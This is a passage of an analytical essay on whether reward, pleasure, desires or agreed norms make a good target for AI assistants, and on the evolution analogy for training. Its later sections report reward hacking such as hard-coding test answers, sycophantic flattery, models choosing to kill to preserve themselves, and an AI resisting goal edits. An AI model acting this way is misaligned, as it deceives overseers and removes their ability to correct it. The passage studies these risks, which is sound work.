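However, the designer would have to decide what goes on the list. If it contains the cues that human brains innately respond to, such as sweetness and smiling faces, the assistant can supply sweets and artificial faces, and supernormal stimuli replace the electrode. If it contains nourishing food and real friends, the assistant has to provide the real things. But then the designer has gone beyond Ana's reward function and used a judgment about what is good for her to decide which of her rewards should count. That may be a sensible way to build an assistant, but the assistant's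 target would no longer be human reward.

### Pleasure, and whether people have a reward function at all

Butlin also thinks researchers have not settled how pleasure is related to reward. If pleasure is the same thing as reward, any very pleasant life is high in reward, including one in Nozick's machine, and reward fails as a target for anyone who thinks such a life is bad. If pleasure is only one kind of reward, life in the machine need not be high in reward, because a person there might have plenty of pleasure but lack the other kinds. The same is true if pleasure is only a signal of reward, because pleasure could then occur without reward, as a smoke alarm can go off without a fire.

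Berridge's evidence that "wanting" and "liking" can occur separately makes it harder to identify pleasure with the dopamine signal that researchers usually treat as a teaching signal for reward. This doesn't make reward a better target, because the less reward has to do with pleasure, the less reason there is to expect a life high in reward to be pleasant. The case for reward is strongest if it includes pleasure but also requires real events. Human reward may be like this, but nobody has shown that it is.

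Finally, Butlin doubts whether people have reward functions. Many researchers think people use several systems for learning values, such as one that forms habits and another that plans ahead. If each system has its own reward function, an AI would need a way to combine them. Suppose one function gives a swim 6 and a dessert 2, while the other gives the swim 1 and the dessert 7. With equal weights, the dessert scores higher, by 4.5 to 3.5. If the first function gets 70 per cent of the weight, the swim scores higher by the same margin. Somebody would have to choose the weights, and knowing which system more often controls Ana's behaviour would not tell them which one is better for her.

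Reinforcement learning may also be a poor model of how people come to value things. On one alternative, which de Font-Reaulx calls the goal-based view, a person is rewarded when they achieve goals they have acquired, such as proving a theorem or seeing their children flourish. An AI that promoted reward in this sense would promote what people want for its own sake, and an electrode that left Ana's goals unmet would usually score badly. De Font-Reaulx objects that people seem to acquire goals by learning, and that learning needs something to aim at. If that is another goal, we still have to explain how the person acquired it.

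These doubts about reward functions differ from the other two because they suggest only that the phrase "a high-reward life" may have no definite meaning, not that such a life would be bad. A company could still build an AI around whatever signal it could measure and call that signal reward. The lack of a definition would not then protect Ana, because the assistant would maximise the signal anyway.

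### The hedonist's defence of lasting bliss

John Stuart Mill seems to offer hedonists a way to condemn the electrode without giving up hedonism. He argued that the pleasures of the intellect, feelings and imagination are more valuable than bodily ones, because people who know both kinds would not give up the higher ones for any amount of the lower. A hedonist could then count Ana's pleasure among the lower ones and conclude that even a huge amount of it cannot replace music and conversation.

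Crisp and Kringelbach (2017), in *Higher and Lower Pleasures Revisited*, argue that evidence about the brain counts against Mill's distinction between higher and lower pleasures. Food, sex, drugs, music, art and seeing loved ones seem to activate an overlapping network. They infer that although listening to an opera and drinking lemonade on a hot day are very different experiences, the pleasure in each is much the same. Having one kind of pleasure would also make it easier for an animal to compare different options. They accept that much of the evidence is still missing, and that thought and pleasure together might produce an experience that is more than the sum of its parts. Similar brain activity also does not prove that two feelings are the same. Still, a hedonist who accepts their view cannot dismiss the pleasure produced by an electrode in the brain just because of its source.

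David Pearce and Andrés Gómez Emilsson both want people to feel far better than they do now, and they think the usual picture of a wirehead has given this aim a bad reputation.

In *Wirehead Hedonism versus paradise engineering*, Pearce compares the lever-pressing rat with soma, the drug that keeps people docile in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*. He considers both degrading and unnecessary. He regards drugs and electrodes as crude stopgaps, and would rather change people's genes so that they are born with a much higher normal level of happiness. Their moods would still rise and fall, but between good and wonderful instead of between miserable and content. The variation matters because feelings carry information. Fear and disgust helped our ancestors avoid danger, and Pearce thinks differences between degrees of well-being could serve the same purpose without the suffering.

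In *Wireheading Done Right*, Gómez Emilsson focuses on the problems with existing ways of producing pleasure. Drugs lose their effect and then leave people feeling worse. Electrodes may avoid that problem, but he accepts that some people would neglect their needs and their children. He also expects that a person with unlimited access to one kind of pleasure would get stuck, for example by repeating a single enjoyable task for hours. He proposes rotating between energetic, spiritual and relaxed kinds of euphoria, and making each one easier to reach after the last, so that a person would have to rest before feeling energetic again. He wants blissful people to keep an accurate picture of the world, to be able to break out of mental loops, and to make other people happier.

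Their position deserves more respect than it usually gets. Someone with severe depression who came to enjoy most days would be better off on every theory of well-being in this section. They would have more pleasure, have what they wanted, and probably find it easier to keep friends and finish things. Pearce also asks what right anyone would have to make others keep suffering once it had become optional, and opponents of wireheading should answer his question.

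But many of the features that make these futures attractive serve practical purposes. Gómez Emilsson argues that blissful people must remain useful, because otherwise beings that care only about surviving and copying themselves will outcompete them. Pearce's variations in mood help people who still have to look after themselves. If an AI earned Ana's living and kept her safe, she would have much less practical need for an accurate picture of the world or informative moods. An assistant maximising her pleasure would then have reason to keep her mood fixed at its highest point. A strict hedonist could object only if something else would give Ana more pleasure. Gómez Emilsson gives ethical as well as practical reasons for letting people explore different states of mind, but if he values that freedom for itself, he values something besides pleasure.

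Their defence therefore makes a strong case that much more pleasure would be good for people, and that the method need not be ugly. It gives less support for making pleasure an AI's only target, because the attractive versions include goods that such an AI would drop as soon as they no longer produced a net gain in pleasure.

### Present desires

An assistant that promoted what Ana wants now would not implant the electrode, because she doesn't want it. It would also have to provide actual friends, since she wants friends and not just the feeling of having them. Her present desires therefore already do better on Butlin's test than her reward signal does.

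Satisfying Ana's desires can still be bad for her. She might badly want a job that would make her miserable, or want to do something dangerous because she has misunderstood the risk. Her desires can also change. If the assistant promotes whatever she wants at each moment, it can gain by changing her into someone who wants things that are easy to supply. If it sticks to the desires she had at 30, it will still be pursuing them when she is 60 and has sensibly changed her mind. The designer could tell it to ignore only the changes it caused, but that would also rule out good changes, such as those prompted by a book it recommended.

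These desires probably owe a great deal to reward. If reward signals are evidence of how good things are, as de Font-Reaulx proposes, the mind's estimates become accurate only if that evidence is not systematically misleading. In his example, the mind is trying to track healthy eating but the signal responds to sugar, so more experience does not correct the error. A person's present desires can therefore contain mistakes that began in the reward system, even when the person no longer pursues reward itself. An AI that promoted those desires would not stimulate the person's brain with an electrode, but it might still provide too much sugary food.

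### Informed preferences

De Font-Reaulx thinks people can correct some of these mistakes by reasoning. Someone wants a doughnut, reads that it contains 600 calories, and wants it less. Informed preferences extend this idea to everything a person wants. They are the preferences the person would have after adequate information and reflection. A life that satisfied them would avoid many ordinary errors, so informed preferences do better on Butlin's test than present desires.

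It is hard to decide what counts as information. If Ana tries the electrode to find out what she would be refusing, the current may make her crave more, and her answer could then reflect the craving instead of anything she has learned. Mill's test has the same weakness, because it relies on people who have experienced both kinds of pleasure. A defensible version of informed preferences would probably allow Ana to read about the electrode and talk to people who have had one removed, but exclude experiences that change what she wants by acting directly on her reward system. That line would be hard to draw exactly, since falling in love presumably acts on the reward system too.

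Reflection also has to start from values a person already has. Ana would judge the electrode by comparing it with other things she values, and evolution and reward helped to shape those too. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) examines how arguments that challenge values because of their evolutionary origins bear on aligning AI. A value is not mistaken just because it evolved. Parents' love for their children has an obvious evolutionary explanation, and few people would stop caring after reflecting on it. But because reflection relies on a person's existing values, it may not reveal a bias that all of them share.

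In practice, nobody can observe what Ana would want under ideal conditions, so the assistant would have to estimate it. If it benefited from a convenient estimate, it could conclude that a wiser Ana would choose whatever was easiest to provide, and treat her objections only as signs that she had not yet thought it through.

### Agreed norms for an AI's role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* questions a common assumption behind these targets, that preferences adequately represent human values. It proposes that AI systems should instead follow norms suited to their social roles, such as general-purpose assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those norms. Good doctors, for example, get consent, stay within their competence and refuse certain requests, rather than trying to maximise some quantity in their patients. Similar norms could forbid Ana's assistant to deceive her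 about her friends, encourage her to depend on it, or alter her brain without the consent a surgeon would need.

Butlin's criterion fits this proposal awkwardly because he designed it for a set of one person's values that an AI would promote. An assistant can follow a norm against deception completely, and then there is no higher score to chase, which removes much of the danger at the extremes. But perfect compliance does not guarantee a good life. An assistant could keep every rule while Ana became lonelier each year, so it would still need some idea of what to help her with, whether from her requests, her informed preferences or a list of goods. Norms work better as limits on how an assistant pursues such a target than as a replacement for one. If the norms were vague, or the assistant looked for loopholes, it would again be searching for the easiest way around a list of bans.

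The people who negotiate the norms also bring desires they learned from reward. Many users like flattery, as Cheng and colleagues found, so they might agree to norms that allow too much of it, and the companies that sell chatbots might be glad to let them. But negotiation has an advantage over reading a single person's values, because it can include people who are not receiving the reward at the time, such as relatives, doctors and former users. If the woman with the thalamic implant had agreed on a rule with her family and doctors beforehand, they could have used it to decide whether to give her the stimulator back.

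## Whether the mismatch is a reason for pessimism about AI

Suppose the developers of Ana's AI assistant replace pleasure as its target with her informed preferences, and add norms against deceiving her or operating on her brain. They still have to train the assistant to pursue this target. Some researchers, citing human evolution, expect training by reward to produce an AI that pursues goals its developers never intended.

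In the electrode case, Ana's assistant did exactly what its makers built it to do, but they had chosen the wrong thing to measure. An AI could also come out of training with unintended goals even if its makers chose a good target. Those goals might have nothing to do with Ana or her brain.

### Evolution as a precedent

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the best-known version of this argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their thesis, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), is that by default people will lose control of any superhuman AI they build. They argue for this partly by analogy with natural selection.

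1. Selection optimised our ancestors for passing on their genes.
2. The minds it produced want other things, such as tasty food, sex, friendship and children.
3. New technology has let people get more of what they want while passing on fewer genes.
4. Developers train AI by a similar process, so trained AIs will also want other things, and the gap will widen as they gain power.

The similarity in step 4 is between selection and gradient descent, the usual method of training a neural network. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers inside it, in whatever direction improves its score. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the two in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the book's online resources, because both blindly adjust a system's insides to produce a required behaviour. Many different desires can produce the same behaviour, so a network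 might score well for reasons that nobody chose.

One objection to step 2 is that many people want children. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *A lot of people want kids* that hardly anyone tries to have as many as possible. Sperm banks have to pay their donors, and most tyrants never used their power to father thousands of children. Even people who long for a family don't seem to care about DNA as such. Suppose a safe treatment replaced all the DNA in a child's cells with other molecular machinery that prevented every illness. Yudkowsky and Soares expect many parents would be thrilled, even though their children would no longer carry their genes. Nobody can test this prediction, but it is hard to disagree with, since adoptive parents already love children who carry none of their genes.

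They expect an AI that cared about friendliness in this way to invent its own equivalent of birth control. For example, an assistant that had come to value grateful messages might one day build a million programs to thank it. The cases differ in an important way, though, because people take the place of natural selection in the AI case, and they would mind very much. When parents choose the treatment, nobody loses anything they care about, since natural selection has no feelings.

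The history behind step 3 is open to dispute. Yudkowsky has written that farming did not break the link between human behaviour and reproduction, and that contraception came much later in a fast burst of technology. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* calls it misleading to suggest that sex reliably led to offspring until contraception recently broke the link. Condom-like devices are at least 5,000 years old, and many premodern peoples knew of herbal methods. If people could limit their families for thousands of years and mostly kept having large ones, the break was less sudden than Yudkowsky suggests. The essay concludes that, as far as the analogy holds, AIs should be much more likely to do what training selected them for. However, modern contraception is far cheaper and more reliable than ancient methods, so the ancient evidence only partly shows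 what people do when they can easily choose.

### Whether human numbers show that evolution succeeded

Jacob Cannell accepts the comparison with evolution but thinks it supports optimism. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), he argues that selection succeeded if we judge it by how many copies of human genes exist. By that measure, he estimates, humans score more than 10,000 times as high as a typical great ape species. He adds that if intelligent species usually lost interest in reproducing, archaeologists should have found the ruins of some that died out. But as far as anyone knows, advanced technology has appeared on Earth only once, so the lack of ruins is weak evidence about how such species usually fare.

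Cannell concedes that many individuals never reproduce. He thinks evolution left several overlapping safeguards, including sexual desire, love of family and an interest in bloodlines, and that it doesn't matter if each one often fails. Some people consciously try to have many descendants, and their genes would become more common if the other safeguards broke down.

Commenters on Cannell's essay objected that he had chosen the wrong measure. Selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, which can happen while a species shrinks. Suppose people with a certain gene have slightly more children than other people, but every copy of the gene slightly reduces the number of children everybody has. The gene will spread through the whole population, even if it drives the species to extinction. Cannell answered that, by this measure, a gene would be a great success if it cut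 a population from 1 million to 10, as long as all 10 survivors carried it. He also argued that selection acts on groups and species as well as on genes.

The commenters seem to be right about the mechanism, since a future benefit to the species doesn't make a gene spread faster today. But Cannell's measure may be more useful for thinking about AI, because developers care mostly about results. If an AI gave people ten thousand times as much of what they wanted, few would complain that it had the wrong motives.

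But Cannell's count covers only the past. Humans became numerous while they had limited power to separate what they enjoyed from having children. If everyone took the treatment that replaces DNA, the number of human genes could fall almost to zero while people were healthier than ever. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that an AI with unintended goals must perform badly while it is weak, so a good record to date fits their view and Cannell's equally well.

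One commenter pointed out that the world still had about 2.3 children per woman, above the 2.1 usually given for a stable population, and that groups with more children would eventually make up most of the population. Selection may correct low fertility in this way, but it would take many generations and would fail if technology changed human life faster than that. AI developers would have a similar problem if they couldn't retrain an AI as fast as it changed the world.

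### Evolution or a single lifetime

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope rejects the comparison altogether. He responds to the prediction that an AI's abilities will at some point leap ahead while the methods that kept it safe stop working, and to the broader claim that human desires show how badly training can go.

Selection shapes a person's desires only indirectly. It changes the genome, which helps to build a brain with certain rewards and ways of learning, and the person then acquires desires through experience. Pope supposes that a brain makes two adjustments a second. Over 20 years that comes to about 1.2 billion adjustments, while selection takes one step per generation. Death erases everything a person has learned except what they passed on through culture.

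Pope's opponents largely accept this description. An early essay by Yudkowsky in the collection Read the Sequences describes DNA as building brains whose reward signals are only distantly connected to reproduction. Byrnes, who is also pessimistic about AI, says in *Natural selection vs gradient descent* that evolution mostly designs an algorithm for learning within a lifetime. They disagree with Pope about what follows for AI. The comparison is easier to follow if we treat evolution and learning within a lifetime as separate stages.

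| | Human beings | An AI trained by reward |
|---|---|---|
| What sets the reward function | Natural selection, over many generations | Developers, who can study the results and change it |
| What learns from the reward | A brain, over a lifetime | A neural network, during training |
| First possible gap | Between reproduction and reward | Between what developers want and what they reward |
| Second possible gap | Between reward and what the person comes to want | Between reward and what the AI comes to want |

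In the usual account of mismatch, evolution trained humans in the ancestral world and then deployed them in the modern one. Pope objects that modern people never trained in the ancestral world. If two children with nearly identical genes grew up in different places, one among foragers and the other beside a supermarket, the second would love ice cream because she had eaten it and found it rewarding. Two copies of a program trained on different games would also play differently, and we wouldn't call that a failure of training.

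He thinks developers could repeat evolution's failure only by making some very strange decisions. They would have to create an inner learner whose objective did not include human values, give it billions of times more optimisation than the process that designed it, and leave it unsupervised. He doubts that anyone would do this even if they cared only about performance. In one method, model-agnostic meta-learning, the inner learner used 10 to 40 times more computing power than the outer process, but later researchers found that they could remove almost all of that inner computation and get about the same performance.

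Pope compares evolution to a car company whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps, and concludes that other carmakers have nothing to learn from it. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* calls this conclusion quite a leap, since the same standard would rule out most arguments from past cases. This seems a fair reply to Pope's strongest claim. People know of very few processes that have produced general intelligence, and it would be odd to ignore one completely. But evolution differs from AI training in so many ways that it deserves much less weight than Yudkowsky and Soares give it.

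Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, add that a genome holds very little information compared with a brain, and none of what an animal learns during its life. Selection therefore has only coarse control over motives, while gradient descent can adjust every parameter in a network. They think human learning is a closer parallel to AI training, and that it is quite predictable. For example, children who grow up where everyone considers lending money at interest immoral will probably think so too.

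That example is reasonable, but upbringing can also fail in ways parents don't notice. Dale and Saad mention a child in a strict religious home who keeps her doubts to herself until she reaches a freer place. Her parents see the behaviour they wanted until she leaves.

*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* compares training a model for a task to breeding animals for a trait, which falls between the two extremes. A breeder, unlike nature, has a purpose and can reject an animal that turns out badly. But breeders select mainly on what they can see, so some of the original worry remains.

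### How reward shapes a learner

If a lifetime is the better comparison, the crucial question is what a learner comes to want when reward trains it directly. Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, disputes the common assumption that it will want reward. He thinks reward strengthens whatever thinking led up to it, and that a learner will seek reward for its own sake only if thoughts about reward were part of that thinking.

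He gives the example of going out for pizza with friends. You think seeing them will be fun and the restaurant is nearby, so you go, and you lift a slice to your mouth. The taste triggers a reward, and your brain strengthens the thoughts and decisions that seem to have led to it. Next time, you are a little more likely to think your friends are fun and to notice the restaurant. You don't automatically become more interested in the reward itself, because you weren't thinking about it.

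The mathematics of the simplest methods supports this reading. In the basic form of policy-gradient learning, which trains a program's choices directly, the update after an action is

change in a parameter = learning rate × reward × effect of that parameter on the log-probability of the action

The reward only scales the adjustment, so a larger reward increases the probability of the same action by more. The rule doesn't require the program to have any concept of reward.

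Turner applies this to a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. The training strengthens the robot's habits of spotting and picking up rubbish. If the robot later discovers the button, it can foresee that pressing the button would train it to press buttons and neglect rubbish. A robot that cares about clearing rubbish therefore has a reason to leave the button alone, much like Tomasik's agent that declines to rewrite its own code.

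Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not eventually produce reward seekers, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If a program earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training also favours programs that seek red objects. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing minds that pursue it. Turner credits conversations with Pope for this insight, yet he uses the evolutionary precedent that Pope rejects to argue against one fear about AI. He needs it only as a counterexample, however, which requires much less support than predicting what AIs will want.

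His argument has limits. He wrote it mainly about policy-gradient methods, and he says that AIXI, a theoretical agent defined as a reward maximiser, would kill people and seize its reward. He also accepts that many people care about pleasure to some degree. He thinks most would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over pizza that gave them no pleasure.

### Declining an addictive drug

Planning complicates the question. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes describes a learner that imagines what each plan would lead to and chooses the one it finds most desirable. It cannot look up its reward function in advance, so it judges plans by desires learned from past rewards. A separate process, which Byrnes calls a "little demon," keeps editing those desires to match the rewards that arrive. In effect, this process applies the prediction errors of reinforcement learning,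 following crude rules without understanding what the desires are about.

Now suppose someone offers Ana cocaine. She has never tried it, but it ruined a colleague's life, and she values taking it at −5. She values an evening with her friends at 4. A dose would in fact give her a reward of 10.

Some reinforcement learning methods are proven to find the most rewarding course of action. Turner points out that such a method would eventually send a person across the world to get cocaine. But real learners don't meet the conditions of the proof, which include trying every possible action. A person who tried them all even once would soon be dead. Ana has never experienced the 10, so she compares −5 with 4 and spends the evening with her friends. She also expects that the drug would change what she wants, and she doesn't want to become someone who neglects her friends for it.

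If she took the drug anyway, prediction errors would start to raise her learned value for it. The first dose is 15 points better than that value predicts. Suppose, as in the earlier drug example, that each error moves the value by half the error's size.

| | Value of cocaine to Ana | Value of an evening with friends |
|---|---|---|
| Before trying it | −5 | 4 |
| After one dose | 2.5 | 4 |
| After two doses | 6.25 | 4 |

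After two doses she would choose the drug. The example leaves out withdrawal and regret, and most people who try an addictive drug do not become addicted. But it shows why she has to foresee the danger and refuse before she has felt the reward. Turner therefore advises keeping cocaine away from children until they can understand addiction, and the reward button away from an AI until it can predict what pressing it would do.

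Knowing how reward works would not by itself make Ana want reward. Byrnes gives the example of a child who learns that sweets are rewarding and later reads that certain brain signals accompany them. The child already expects the reward from the sweets, so no prediction error is left to attach a new desire to the signals, which resembles the blocking effect in rats. Timing matters too, because the brain may give most of the credit to whatever came just before the surprise.

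Byrnes distinguishes a weak drive to wirehead, in which a learner wants more reward if all else is equal, from a strong drive, in which it wants nothing else. He thinks almost all people have the weak drive at most, and he expects something similar in AIs that learn as people do. That would still leave a risk, because an AI might give up other things for reward when the sacrifice was small enough.

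### Values that the reward did not specify

Ana's refusal of cocaine is encouraging for anyone who fears that AIs will inevitably seize control of their own rewards, because it shows that a creature shaped by reward can come to care about other things and defend them. It should be less encouraging to a developer who hoped to choose an AI's goals by choosing its reward. Ana's reward function gives 10 for cocaine, but she turns it down because of values she learned from smaller rewards. This is good for her, since a high reward doesn't make cocaine worth having. But the same independence would be a fault in an AI whose reward captured exactly what its developers wanted.

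The foresight that keeps Ana off cocaine could also make a badly trained AI very hard to fix. Byrnes says he wouldn't mind if his taste in ice cream shifted from chocolate to strawberry, but he would mind very much if his brain gradually made him stop loving his children. An AI that understood its own training might feel the same about its goals and try to sabotage the process that edits them. AI safety researchers call the opposite disposition, a willingness to be corrected, corrigibility. Byrnes thinks developers might be able to train an AI to value being corrected, though he suspects they would need tools for reading its thoughts.

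Pope draws a more hopeful lesson from lifetime learning. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, he says the best way to align an AI is to have it form values, as far as possible, the way people do. He compares this to copying a painting. A photograph reproduces the colours accurately, but a painter working by hand may also reproduce the texture of the brushwork without knowing that it mattered. Since nobody has a complete list of what people value, he thinks copying the process that forms values is safer than specifying the values directly.

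He thinks brains and language models already learn in fairly similar ways. Brains learn mostly by predicting what they will sense next, and language models mostly by predicting text, both with some reward on top. The genome supplies the brain's starting structure, but he thinks it specifies little about particular behaviours.

Much of the argument depends on that last claim. A child's rewards include food, touch and company, and no developer has a full description of them. If those rewards matter a great deal, a language model that learns from text is missing much of what makes people kind. Yudkowsky and Soares make the related point that a program can imitate a friendly person without becoming friendly, just as it can predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk. The human process doesn't always turn out well either, since humanity includes sociopaths and sadists, as Dale and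 Saad observe.

Lifetime learning therefore gives some support to both sides. People can partly predict the effects of reward and upbringing, which gives them more control than evolution had. But the results vary, and nobody has shown that this variation would be tolerable in an AI with far more power than any person.

### Language models that exploit their reward

Reward exploitation, often called reward hacking, means getting a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. Suppose a language model has to write a program that sorts lists, and it earns reward if the program passes three tests. It could write a program that sorts nothing and returns the correct answers to those three tests. If training doesn't catch this, it will make such tricks more common.

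Yudkowsky and Soares cite real cases as evidence for their view. Their list, as quoted by Barnett and colleagues, includes Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheating on coding tasks, ChatGPT flattering its users after an update, and other models in an invented scenario choosing to kill a person to preserve themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares think one would expect this behaviour if training gives AIs alien drives that only mostly coincide with helpfulness. Barnett and colleagues reply that the behaviour isn't alien, because people also cheat, flatter and protect themselves. But they count flattery and reward exploitation among the most plausible sources of future risk, because both already happen.

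Cheating on a coding test clearly shows the first gap in the table, between what developers want and what they reward. It is much weaker evidence about the second, because different motives could lead to the same cheating. The model might want reward, want tests to pass, or have learned a habit of taking shortcuts without wanting anything in particular. It might even have understood its job as passing the tests.

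A more telling experiment would separate the reward from the task. Researchers could put a model in situations unlike its training and let it choose between finishing a job for no reward and getting the reward without finishing the job. By Turner's definition, a reward optimiser would reliably take the reward. A model with a narrow habit of cheating on tests would probably do so less consistently. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained on ratings learned to manipulate simulated users, but that experiment could not show whether the chatbots wanted approval or had just learned a way of talking.

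Language models have also weakened one part of Turner's argument. When he made it in 2022, he saw no reason for a learner to think about reward early in training. In 2025, he added that he had overlooked what models learn from text before reinforcement learning begins. A model trained on text about reward could well have thoughts about it from the start, and reinforcement learning might strengthen them. He now treats this as an empirical question.

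The two sides also disagree about how much a model's good behaviour shows about its goals. Yudkowsky and Soares say that friendliness is weak evidence, because developers trained the model to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings in home-made biscuits is trying to poison the office. The comparison isn't quite fair, because nobody trained the coworker to bring biscuits. But by the same reasoning, Yudkowsky and Soares should also treat cheating as weak evidence of an alien goal, since training can produce cheating without one.

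Barnett and colleagues are more confident about fixing such problems because developers have repeatedly released models, found faults and corrected them. They credit this process with making models much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Yudkowsky and Soares, like Byrnes, expect the process to fail once an AI is powerful enough, so they think safety methods must work on the first such AI. Barnett and colleagues see no sharp line between AIs that people can correct and AIs that they can't. They point out that Microsoft is already too powerful to shut down easily and too weak to take over the world, and they expect AIs to pass through a similar middle range in which people can still learn from mistakes. Whether AIs stay in that range long enough depends on how fast they improve, which we can't determine from the history of evolution.

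### Whether evolved values can be a target at all

Evolution also raises a doubt about the developers' own values. If selection shaped what people care about, and selection favours reproduction rather than truth, then human values may be a poor target in any form. Philosophers call this an evolutionary debunking argument.

Dale and Saad adapt an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learn that somebody gave you a pill to make you believe it. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. In a debunking argument, natural selection takes the place of the pill. Sharon Street, for example, argues that selection heavily influenced our values regardless of whether they were true, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if they matched moral truths that don't depend on us.

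If this argument discredits every human value, it leaves developers with no better target. They could tell an AI to follow the true moral theory, whatever that is, but their judgment that this is a good instruction would itself be an evolved value. Dale and Saad consider such sweeping arguments the least plausible kind, partly because it may be more reasonable to reject the argument than to give up so many beliefs.

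Street herself concludes that moral facts depend on our attitudes. On that view, an evolutionary origin need not discredit our values, just as nobody thinks table manners are mistaken merely because a different history would have produced different ones. This would protect much of what matters to Ana. If friendship is good for her partly because she cares about it on reflection, it makes little difference why humans came to care about it. But Dale and Saad warn that the view doesn't protect every value. If people with full information would drop a value on learning where it came from, the value was a mistake by the standard of informed preferences.

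Narrower debunking arguments are harder to dismiss. Philosophers have used them against selfishness, the desire for retribution and the belief that humans matter more than other animals. Even if developers had chosen human preferences as an AI's target, these arguments could change the target, because some people would want the AI to take such arguments into account. They could also affect whose preferences the AI counts.

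Evolution explains why people think pleasure is good at least as well as it explains why Ana values her friends. A hedonist who defends the electrode by using evolution to argue that perhaps only the pleasure her friends gave her was ever really good therefore needs a further reason to exempt pleasure from the same argument. The hedonist might claim that we know pleasure is good directly from feeling it. Critics can ask why that feeling should be more trustworthy than our considered judgments about friendship.

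An AI might make this kind of mistake by itself. Dale and Saad imagine an AI that is trained to accept a debunking argument against tribalism and then also rejects the importance of friends and family. An AI might also deliberately look for arguments that would leave it with values that are easier to satisfy. Hiding the arguments wouldn't work for long, since a capable AI could find them or think of them, and might conclude from the secrecy that they were sound. Dale and Saad want AIs to err towards changing their values too little, because responding wrongly to a debunking argument could make a safe AI dangerous, and responding correctly wouldn't fix an AI that was already dangerous.

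Dale and Saad suggest giving power to a parliament of AIs with different outlooks, which could act only when most or all of its members agreed. In their example, one version of GPT-4 reasons as a utilitarian, another as a believer in strict moral duties, and a third from common-sense morality. Researchers would show them invented evidence that evolution alone explains why people think early death is bad, then ask them to vote on killing someone in exchange for a slightly larger budget. A single vote against would prevent the killing. Dale and Saad accept that members might collude, and that the approach suits only situations in which it is safe to do nothing, which rules out driving on a motorway. Three versions of one model might also miss the same problem, even if researchers had told them to argue differently.
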